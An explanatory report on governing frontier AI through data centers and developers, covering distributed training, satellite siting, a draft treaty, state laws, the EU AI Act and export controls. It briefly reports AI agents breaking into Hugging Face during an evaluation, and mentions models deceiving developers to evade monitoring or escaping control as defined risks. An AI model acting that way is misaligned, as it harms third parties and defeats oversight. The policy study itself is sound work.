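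Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its successful attempts at a problem, is easier to divide between sites. A distant site can produce attempts with a copy of the model that is a few rounds old, then send back the text, which is far smaller than a gradient. The company Prime Intellect combined the work of more than 800 contributors this way in a run called INTELLECT-2. The machines that made attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, so about 80 percent of the computing needed only occasional contact with other sites.

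Frontier developers now put a growing share of their compute into this kind of training, so distance is less of an obstacle than it was when nearly all training consisted of predicting the next word of existing text. This trend could reverse if a future method needed constant communication between all the chips, because a developer would then need one giant campus rather than ten smaller ones to use it.

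### A few linked campuses, or thousands of small machines

People use "distributed training" for two very different arrangements, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates. In one, large cloud companies train across several of their own sites, with dedicated fiber and rows of identical chips. In the other, communities train a model together over the internet, with whatever machines and connections their members can offer.

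Frontier developers already split training between data centers, at least over short distances. Google trained Gemini 2.5, a frontier model of 2025, across several data center buildings near one another. Its groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus would suit this approach, but that doesn't prove Google trains a single model across them. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft has said it wants a network for training across distant regions, and its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, both of which OpenAI uses, are obvious candidates.

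The public evidence that training can be split between sites is stronger for neighboring buildings than for distant campuses, where it consists of a test and some construction plans. Developers have little reason to announce how they divide a training run, so they may be further along than the public evidence shows.

Most companies would still prefer one big site if they could get the power. Every long link is another thing that can fail, and a network that crosses several states needs permits from all of them. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to split training only when they run out of alternatives, which it thinks will happen by the time they need 10 gigawatts. Each site would then use between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

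The data centers in a split run would still be large. The smallest of the 23 in Epoch AI's imagined network would have a capacity of 300 megawatts, compared with an average of about 160 for the 99 sites in its directory. Splitting a frontier run would give more towns a large data center, mostly in places with spare electricity, but it would not move the computing closer to San Francisco.

Training over the internet is much harder. A typical home connection can upload about 60 megabits per second, more than 16,000 times slower than the one-terabit link in the example above. Epoch AI calculates that if contributors with such connections exchanged full gradients after every round, they would need 5,000 years to train a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek's V3.

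People have used methods such as DiLoCo to train real models this way, though none near the frontier. INTELLECT-1, also by Prime Intellect, has 10 billion parameters. Its contributors computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so communication took up roughly a sixth of the run. As of December 2025, the largest runs to train a model from scratch over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier models.

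The active networks were small as well. The biggest that Epoch AI found, Templar, had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data center of the time. Colossus 2 has grown since then. If its chips achieve 30 percent of their rated speed, it is now nearly 1,000 times faster than Templar was then, though Templar may have grown too.

Internet-wide training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet-wide training would catch up in a little over five years. Epoch AI thinks the faster growth could last three to six years but doubts that such networks can gather enough computing power. It looked at two earlier projects to judge how far such a network might get.

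Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, used people's computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the runs that produced GPT-4 and other models of that generation. Bitcoin suggests that a shared network could grow much larger. Its network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data center capacity, which could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But Bitcoin's contributors earn something they can sell, and it isn't clear that contributors to a shared AI model would too.

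Epoch AI concludes that these networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times in the coming years but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Better algorithms and cheaper chips will let them train more capable models with the same amount of computation, so they could still produce useful models that lag behind the best. A company that can afford a gigawatt campus has no reason to join them, since its own chips would do the same work faster and with less waste.

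## The case for governing data centers where they stand

People who want to govern AI through its data centers start from the fact that even a frontier training run split between several sites needs campuses that draw hundreds of megawatts. A campus of that size is hard to hide or to move at short notice, and the host government can count its chips and meter and cut off its electricity.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues think this matters most for countries that are neither home to the developers, as the United States is, nor an important market for them, as the European Union is. Such a country could still set rules for the AI data centers it hosts.

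### What a site rule would require

A site rule would begin with a register of large data centers, like the one Norway has. For frontier AI, the register would also need to list the number and type of chips, their owner and the companies that use them.

The regulator would then need reports on large training runs. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that companies holding large amounts of compute report their computation to a national agency and, once countries have agreed on one, to an international agency too. Later, the hardware would send the figures directly to the international agency, which would make it harder for a company to understate them. Richardson and colleagues note that the companies that run data centers could help by keeping records, verifying what developers promise about their use of compute, and enforcing the rules.

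Inspectors would compare the chips in the building with the register, and the power use and network traffic with the work the operator had declared. If something was wrong, the regulator would need the legal power to stop the run, by ordering the operator to disconnect a customer or by having the chips switched off. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a government could also act earlier, by refusing to let training start until someone had audited the algorithms and data and certified that they met local rules.

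An inspector can't tell whether a model is safe by measuring a data center's power use, though. The people who know what the model is for and how it did in testing work for the developer and may be in another country. Site rules are better suited to things an inspector can measure there, such as how many chips a building holds or whether a training run is over a legal limit.

### Finding the sites

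A government that wants to inspect data centers has to know where they are. Epoch AI finds them without any legal powers, mostly from news, satellite images and public documents. To tell an AI data center from a warehouse, its analysts look for a line of backup generators, an electrical substation, and cooling equipment outside the building, such as the chillers at Abilene. Substations are harder to recognize in China, where they are often inside a building, but analysts can still identify them by the cables coming out.

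The search can start from very little information. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found a group of large buildings and confirmed that these were Amazon's by comparing them with a site they already knew in Indiana.

Permits provide much of the information missing from a photograph. A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and may include blueprints and the owner's name. However, officials don't always recognize a data center. *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) mentions advice from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, on identifying one behind a vague project description such as "light industrial."

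Cooling equipment also gives an estimate of size, because nearly all the electricity that goes into the computers comes out as heat. Epoch AI uses the formula:

power for computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and used their model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion.

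Other estimates are less exact. For Abilene, six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Epoch AI believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. When the analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for another type of cooling, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size.

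This method misses some data centers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI may also never hear of many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute. By December 3, 2026, the group estimated that it had covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Governments could do much better with sales records, electricity bills and mandatory reporting. Epoch AI's results are strong evidence that a country could not hide a gigawatt campus for long, but much weaker evidence about whether it could hide a few thousand chips in an ordinary office park.

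### Which countries have anything to inspect

Lehdonvirta and colleagues wanted to know which governments could use this kind of authority. In October 2023 they took a census of the cloud regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A cloud region is a group of connected data centers in one area, and customers who rent computing power choose which region to use. The researchers checked the companies' websites and customer pages for each region's location and the Nvidia chips it offered.

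They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27 of the regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. The newest chip, the H100, was available only in eight American regions and one in the Netherlands.

The researchers then sorted countries by the best chips on offer:

| Group | Countries | Best chips available | What the government could influence |
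|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17 | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023) | Training and use of AI models |
| Compute South | 13 | V100 (2017) | Mainly the use of models |
| Compute Desert | All others | None | Neither, through public cloud sites |

The first group is mostly rich countries, apart from China and India. Every country in the second group except Switzerland is in the Global South. According to the study, all countries that the International Monetary Fund classes as low-income or lower-middle-income are in the third group, although its table puts India in the first.

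These counts are out of date, and they were always rough. A region with a handful of H100s counted as much as one with tens of thousands, because cloud companies keep the quantities secret. The census also left out Google's own chips and every private or government data center. Finland is therefore classed as part of the Compute Desert, although a European supercomputer there has nearly 12,000 GPUs. Norway, the country with the registration rule, is also in the Compute Desert. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions and no GPUs in 2023 but is now building one of the largest AI sites in the world. Malaysia, which had only V100s, now hosts large sites too.

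In a 2025 update quoted by Deloitte, the Oxford researchers found that 34 countries hosted public AI compute, up from 30, and that 24 of them had chips suitable for training, up from 17. Some of the increase may come from a wider count, because the new study included European cloud companies, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The researchers also examined who owns the data centers and who makes the chips, which *Beyond Training* (2026) treats as separate levels of control over compute. Deloitte reports that American and Chinese companies managed 90 percent of the total, so a host government often has to deal with a foreign operator.

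Most countries cannot use site rules to influence frontier AI. Roughly 160 of the world's about 195 countries had no public AI compute in 2025, so their governments had no such data centers to inspect. Rich countries in this position could build their own data centers or put diplomatic pressure on the host countries, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues see few such options for poor ones.

Countries with only older chips could still decide which models run on local machines. *Beyond Training* describes how cloud companies already sell customers the option of keeping a model's work within a chosen region, so a government could require this for services it cares about. The choice of regions is limited, however. Anthropic's own setting offers only the United States or the whole world, though cloud companies that host its models offer more.

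It is unclear whether the gap will close. New chips may reach the United States first and spread later, in which case other countries need only wait. But one specialist interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that very few customers do groundbreaking AI development, so a cloud company gains more from "a few super units" than from spreading its best chips around the world. Developers elsewhere can send their training jobs to those units, which leaves little reason to build more. The Emirati and Malaysian projects suggest that the number of host countries will grow anyway, but probably only by a few that have plenty of electricity and money.

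### A treaty for monitored data centers

An international agreement could give countries without data centers some say over those that have them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft of one. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects AI much smarter than people to cause a catastrophe if companies build it with present methods. Their treaty would therefore stop frontier development, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join.

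The rules for training depend on the number of operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring during the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the size at which President Biden's order required developers to notify the government. The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10²³ operations. In the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its code and an estimate of the run's size, and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing before the run could start. The technical staff could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

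To enforce this, the treaty would require every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than hobbyists spend but within reach of a well-funded university laboratory. The number comes from the limits on training. If 16 H100s run at half their rated speed, they perform:

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

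At that rate they take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared set of chips could do a small run without permission, but a prohibited one would take much longer. The data center at New Carlisle, also at half speed, would reach 10²⁴ in about 20 minutes.

Governments would have 120 days to list the location, type, number and connections of all these chips, and would update the list every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small groups of chips might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

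Inside the facilities, the monitors would use cameras, in-person inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the technical staff could rerun some of that work to check the declaration. If nobody could verify a facility's activities, its AI chips would have to stay off. Scher and colleagues point out that some private businesses are already inspected continuously, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

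The difficulty of finding chips depends heavily on how many are together. The draft's appendix sets out a timetable that begins with the largest sites:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration | Value of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
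| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not listed as useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not listed as useful |

The two middle columns nearly match, meaning inspectors would try to reach each size of site by about the time it could complete a prohibited run. This order is sensible, but the two-year target for the smallest groups doesn't fit the treaty's deadline of 120 days. Scher and colleagues admit that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. Satellites would not help, since 16 H100s use only about 11 kilowatts, so investigators would depend on sales records, informants and sting operations.

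A government that wanted to cheat would be a bigger problem than a university that forgot to register, because it could hide a site from its own inspectors as well as foreign ones. The draft treaty allows inspections at short notice, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies would be expected to keep watching each other. Scher and colleagues think such agencies could probably find data centers as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 10 megawatts. If a country broke the treaty openly, inspectors could report it but not stop it. The draft would then permit sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facility.

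Counting chips would also become less informative over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as good as one that needs 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict AI research. That restriction goes well beyond any rule about data center sites and is likely to be among the least popular parts of the treaty.

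The draft also assumes that inspectors can allow inference while preventing training, and that existing models aren't capable enough for their ordinary use to speed up dangerous research. That was reasonable in August 2025, but it is weaker now that agents complete many of the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. An inspector would now need to know what the models in a data center were working on, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would be more invasive. One of their methods for distinguishing training from inference, limiting how fast chips can exchange data, would also do little against reinforcement learning, most of which can run over slow links.

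Scher and colleagues say that no government is ready to sign this treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests starting with smaller steps, such as each country tracking its own chips and giving notice of major training runs. These steps would be useful even if the treaty never followed.

### States and cities that already have the power

American states and cities can already stop a data center from opening, and many are doing so. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause permits for large data centers. Her order applies to sites that use or could use 50 megawatts or more, including those with no AI chips. At the efficiency of the largest current sites, 50 megawatts can power very roughly 30,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents, far above the treaty's 16.

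The order suspends only certain state environmental approvals, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a law firm's guide. A project that needs only local permits may be able to go ahead. The pause is to last while the state studies the effects of data centers, for up to one year according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, but the law firm Hodgson Russ expected Governor Hochul to veto it.

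Local governments have gone further by pausing data center development. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counts at least 100 localities that had approved pauses by late July, and Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that most states had at least one. Some pauses apply where no developer has proposed a specific project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031.

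Voters in local ballot measures have mostly favored tighter control of data centers. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, cites a count of at least 50 such measures in 13 states during the year. Voters had decided 47 of them by November 4, and in 46 cases they favored tighter control, either by approving a restriction or by rejecting a plan to encourage building. The margin is impressive, but the measures were in places where data centers were already controversial, so the results don't measure opinion across the whole country.

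Hardly any of this is about the safety of AI models. New York's study will cover energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The order exempts sites used mainly for research, which would be an odd choice in a rule meant to control frontier AI. Memphis has the largest AI data center in the world. Its council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause and then passed the 135-day one by 7–5. Greenwood reports that the city's draft ordinance covers electricity, backup generators, water, wastewater, traffic, lighting, vibration, noise and air quality. The same subjects came up in Marshalltown, Iowa, and Boise, Idaho.

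Some opponents have wider worries. Brookings mentions fears that AI will take jobs and that technology companies are gaining too much power, and it describes data centers as the physical form of an industry that people increasingly distrust. A resident who fears AI may well talk about water at a council meeting because the council has authority over water. The official reasons could therefore understate how much AI itself matters to voters, though the evidence doesn't show by how much.

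A bill in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would use control over sites to force a decision about AI. It would pause AI data centers above 20 megawatts that have high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, along with sites that develop or run AI models on a large scale. The pause would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law to ensure Americans' "safety and prosperity." Brookings reports that the bill has made little progress.

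### Whether a moratorium is oversight

Brookings argues that a pause on new data centers may calm local opposition for a while but wouldn't give anyone lasting control. A pause doesn't affect projects already under way, and demand for computing power will continue. Brookings argues that communities would gain more from requirements that companies disclose their plans, regular audits of each site's effects, and rules that keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. Better information is particularly important because researchers can't get the companies' own data, so their estimates of the environmental effects vary greatly.

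Defenders of moratoria reply that officials need time to write such rules. Jackson and Bernard point out that many local governments say they will use the pause to collect information and develop guidelines. They add that Cuyahoga County has already published recommendations others could adapt. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* makes a similar case for whole states, partly because a new data center can raise electricity bills far outside the town that approved it.

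The two sides are closer than Brookings' title implies. Brookings accepts that a moratorium can work if officials use it to gather data and negotiate with companies, which is what Jackson and Bernard recommend. Whether the current pauses succeed depends on what rules New York and the others have written by the time they end. If a state then issues permits as before, it will have delayed some buildings without learning much.

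Even a successful local process would oversee only a building and its neighbors' electricity bills. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, calls blocking construction a tempting shortcut and says the harder task is democratic oversight of how AI develops. Moratoria apply only to data centers that don't exist yet, so when Memphis paused new applications, SpaceX and Anthropic could go on training models at Colossus 2.

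States could nevertheless build on what they already do. Officials who ask a developer how much power and water a site will use could also ask which chips it will hold, who will use them and whether they will train frontier models. They could make permits conditional on keeping those answers up to date, which would create the kind of register that compute governance needs. Texas would be the most useful place to try this because it has the most large sites. Data Center Watch reports that Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit there and a statewide pause on grid connections in the summer of 2026. A planning department could collect the information, but it would need help from people who understand AI to interpret it.

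## The case for governing the companies

A planning department can ask which chips a building holds, but the people who decide what to train there usually work in another state or country. Rules could instead apply to the company, either the developer or the data center operator, wherever its machines are. Such a rule would apply to Anthropic in both Indiana and Tennessee, and would still apply if it split one training run among five sites.

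Governing the companies is practical because they are clustered in a few cities. The developers listed earlier are all in the United States, Britain, France or China, so four national governments could regulate every one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have their head offices in the Bay Area, which gives California unusual influence. Regulating compute sites instead would require far more governments to cooperate, since 34 countries hosted public AI compute in 2025, and would not cover developers' test results and incident records.

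### Three state laws with one template

California's SB 53 was the country's first law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version she signed in March 2026 as close to California's law. Illinois enacted its own law on July 6, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

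AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have very similar texts. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in President Biden's revoked order. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by calling the last part of training something else.

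Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A startup that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue would be exempt from most of them, however large its model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some main duties from January 2028 |
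| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Required link to the state | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly there | Developers must register if they develop, deploy or operate a model at least partly there |

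A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. The developer must follow this framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

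None of the three states requires a developer to get approval for a training run or a release. The developer writes its own safety standards, and the state can punish it for breaking them or lying about them. A developer that promises little is therefore less likely to break its standards. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey still considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

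The fines are also small. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher uses about $600,000 of AI a year, so California's maximum fine is less than the price of two years of that researcher's use. A large developer could afford that, and probably has more to fear from publicity or a separate lawsuit. Illinois's audits may be more effective than its fines, because the auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the developer's obligations. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

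### What difference a head office makes

None of the three laws applies based on where a developer has its head office. New York and Illinois ask for the address of a company's principal place of business, but only as part of its registration. New York's law would cover a company in Paris or Shenzhen that passed the thresholds and offered its model in New York. California's act doesn't mention any connection with the state.

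A head office matters more in court. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), courts in a US state can normally hear a case about anything a company does, anywhere, if the company is incorporated or has its principal place of business in that state. Courts in other states generally need a link between the complaint and the company's activities in their state. This requirement makes little difference for a chatbot that people use in all 50 states.

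California's authority is most valuable for models that developers keep to themselves, because outsiders know least about them. Suppose OpenAI trained a model in Texas and only its staff in San Francisco used it. New York's act wouldn't apply, because nobody had developed, deployed or operated the model in New York. California could still require OpenAI to report the risks of using it internally.

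Where researchers work also affects their legal protection as whistleblowers. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage safety risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. Illinois offers similar protection, but a state's employment law mainly protects people who work there, and the largest frontier developers employ far more researchers around San Francisco than around Chicago.

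In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Hugging Face has its head office in New York, but a California court can hear the case because OpenAI is based in California.

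It is unclear whether SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the break-in as a critical safety incident. The definition covers certain deaths and injuries, and harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a cybersecurity evaluation that got out of control fits that description. The lawsuit is evidence that California is willing to confront a company it hosts, but it is too recent to show whether the state can win.

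California, the companies' home state, also has political influence. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* points to the developers' presence and the state's economy, which produces 14.5 percent of American GDP. When Newsom signed SB 53, he offered it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since adopted much of it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California implements the law will affect AI governance around the world.

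### Europe's power over companies that sell there

The European Union has only one of the better-known frontier developers, Mistral, but its AI Act also covers foreign companies that offer general-purpose models there. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, so European officials can deal with the company without going abroad.

Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole European market. The EU threshold is a tenth of the American states' threshold, so New Carlisle would reach it in under two hours at its rated speed.

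A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing one. The developer of a model in this category must test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The EU's fines are much larger than the states'. The Act gave the Commission power from August 2026 to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, 200 times New York's highest fine for a single repeat violation. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, which is a serious threat to a company that earns a good share of its revenue there.

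Incident reporting has been less impressive. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. The Institute thinks legal uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. Unless Europe clarifies the duty, a developer can withhold information without clearly breaking the law.

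Europe also has much less power over models that never reach its market. A company might use an internal model to help design a product that it later sells in Paris, but the AI Office would learn of the product first. The company's home government can ask questions earlier.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Governments can also regulate the companies that supply computing power. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that cloud companies protect their data centers and customers' models from theft. Richardson and colleagues take from this work their suggestion that operators also act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

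A cloud company can do a good deal of this without reading a customer's data or code. It already knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has rented and for how long. For a customer with 20,000 H100s, the most computing that two weeks could provide is:

20,000 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵ per second) × 1.21 million seconds ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The customer can't have passed 10²⁶ operations on those chips in that time, even at full rated speed. After about 29 days the maximum exceeds 10²⁶, and the cloud company would have reason to ask what the customer was doing. Power use and network traffic also give clues, because chips that train a model together exchange data in a different pattern from chips that answer users' questions.

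A customer could avoid notice by renting half its chips from Amazon and half from Microsoft. Neither company would know the total, so both would have to report to a regulator that could add up the figures. The regulator would also need to know when two customers with different names belonged to the same developer. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models with dangerous capabilities.

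The method works less well when the developer owns the machines. Google, Meta and SpaceX all train models in their own data centers, so they would be checking themselves. Even a separate cloud company may be reluctant to enforce a rule against its customer. Amazon supplies Anthropic with a vast amount of compute and is also one of its largest investors, so disconnecting Anthropic would cost Amazon revenue and reduce the value of its stake. A regulator would need to penalize cloud companies that ignored violations.

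Governing operators is useful internationally because so many of them are American. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated only 18 percent of 775 foreign data center projects but 48 percent by value, so their projects were evidently much larger than average. Among projects described as having AI uses, American companies operated 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value.

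Richardson and colleagues combined the 48 percent with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's data center capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

On this estimate the US government could claim authority over about three-quarters of the world's compute, by territory or through American operators. For AI compute the share may be higher. Epoch AI's figures put 72 percent of it in the United States and 10 percent in China. If American companies operate 56 percent of the remaining 18 percent, and none of the Chinese part, the result is:

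0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56) ≈ 0.82

Both calculations are rough. Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before some of today's largest foreign projects. They used investment as a stand-in for compute and included data centers that companies had only planned. Chinese projects are especially likely to be missing, because China publishes little about them. The estimate that Chinese companies operated 5 percent of the value is therefore probably too low, and the American shares may be too high. But some of the projects with no known operator may be American.

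American authority also varies from country to country. Richardson and colleagues identified large projects in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no known American or Chinese operator. Where an American company runs the site, the host government may resent American orders, and the researchers expect the United States would have to negotiate. Governing the companies extends the reach of the country that already has the most compute and offers little to countries whose companies don't run data centers abroad.

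### Washington's power over two models

The federal government showed in June 2026 how quickly a home government can act. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1.

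OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen the government take down a competitor's product is unlikely to treat its requests as optional.

These events are strong evidence that governing the company can work. The government didn't need to find the machines that ran Anthropic's models or ask Indiana and Tennessee for help. But the events also show how much power this approach gives to officials whose reasons outsiders can't examine. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still withholding details of the framework in early November. Without those details, developers can't plan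 for the standard, and the public can't tell whether officials are applying it equally to every company.

Export controls are also awkward for this purpose, because a model can be dangerous to Americans too. A developer might comply by keeping a model inside the country, or inside the company, without making it any safer. The three state laws are much weaker, but they require developers to assess the risks of internal use.

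### Whether a home government would be too lenient

A government that hosts the industry has reasons to regulate it lightly. Frontier developers pay taxes and employ highly paid voters, and they could move some of those jobs elsewhere. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could miss dangerous smaller ones, but a year later he signed a law with the same 10²⁶ threshold.

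Illinois, where no frontier developer has its head office, then adopted a requirement for outside audits. This fits the idea that states with less to lose are willing to be stricter, but one example is weak evidence. Illinois also acted last, so its legislators could copy rules that developers were already following in California and add to them.

National governments face the same temptation, and military competition gives them a further reason for leniency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears slowing development. Yet the same government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. The government seems reluctant to impose general rules on its developers but willing to intervene abruptly when it sees a threat to national security.

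Leniency matters even more to people abroad. Someone in Kenya or Brazil may use an American model every day, or suffer from a cyberattack that it helped carry out, but can't vote for the governor of California. Europe's rules for its own market provide some protection because developers may apply the same safety measures everywhere. Countries with smaller markets have less bargaining power. They could act together, as EU members do, but a developer might leave a small market rather than change how it trains its models.

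### Whether fifty states would make fifty rules

Critics of the state laws often warn of a patchwork. President Trump made this argument in his December 2025 order, with particular concern for startups, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, Patrick McLaughlin calls it a "50-state tollbooth problem," comparing it to the many stops medieval ships had to make on the Rhine. The comparison is partly apt, since New York and Illinois both charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws.

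So far the frontier laws don't contradict one another. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in all three states, and an Illinois audit breaks no rule in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have effectively become a national standard, although developers must still deal with different agencies. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the states appear to have coordinated them. The concern for startups is also weak here, because few startups train models with 10²⁶ operations and the heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

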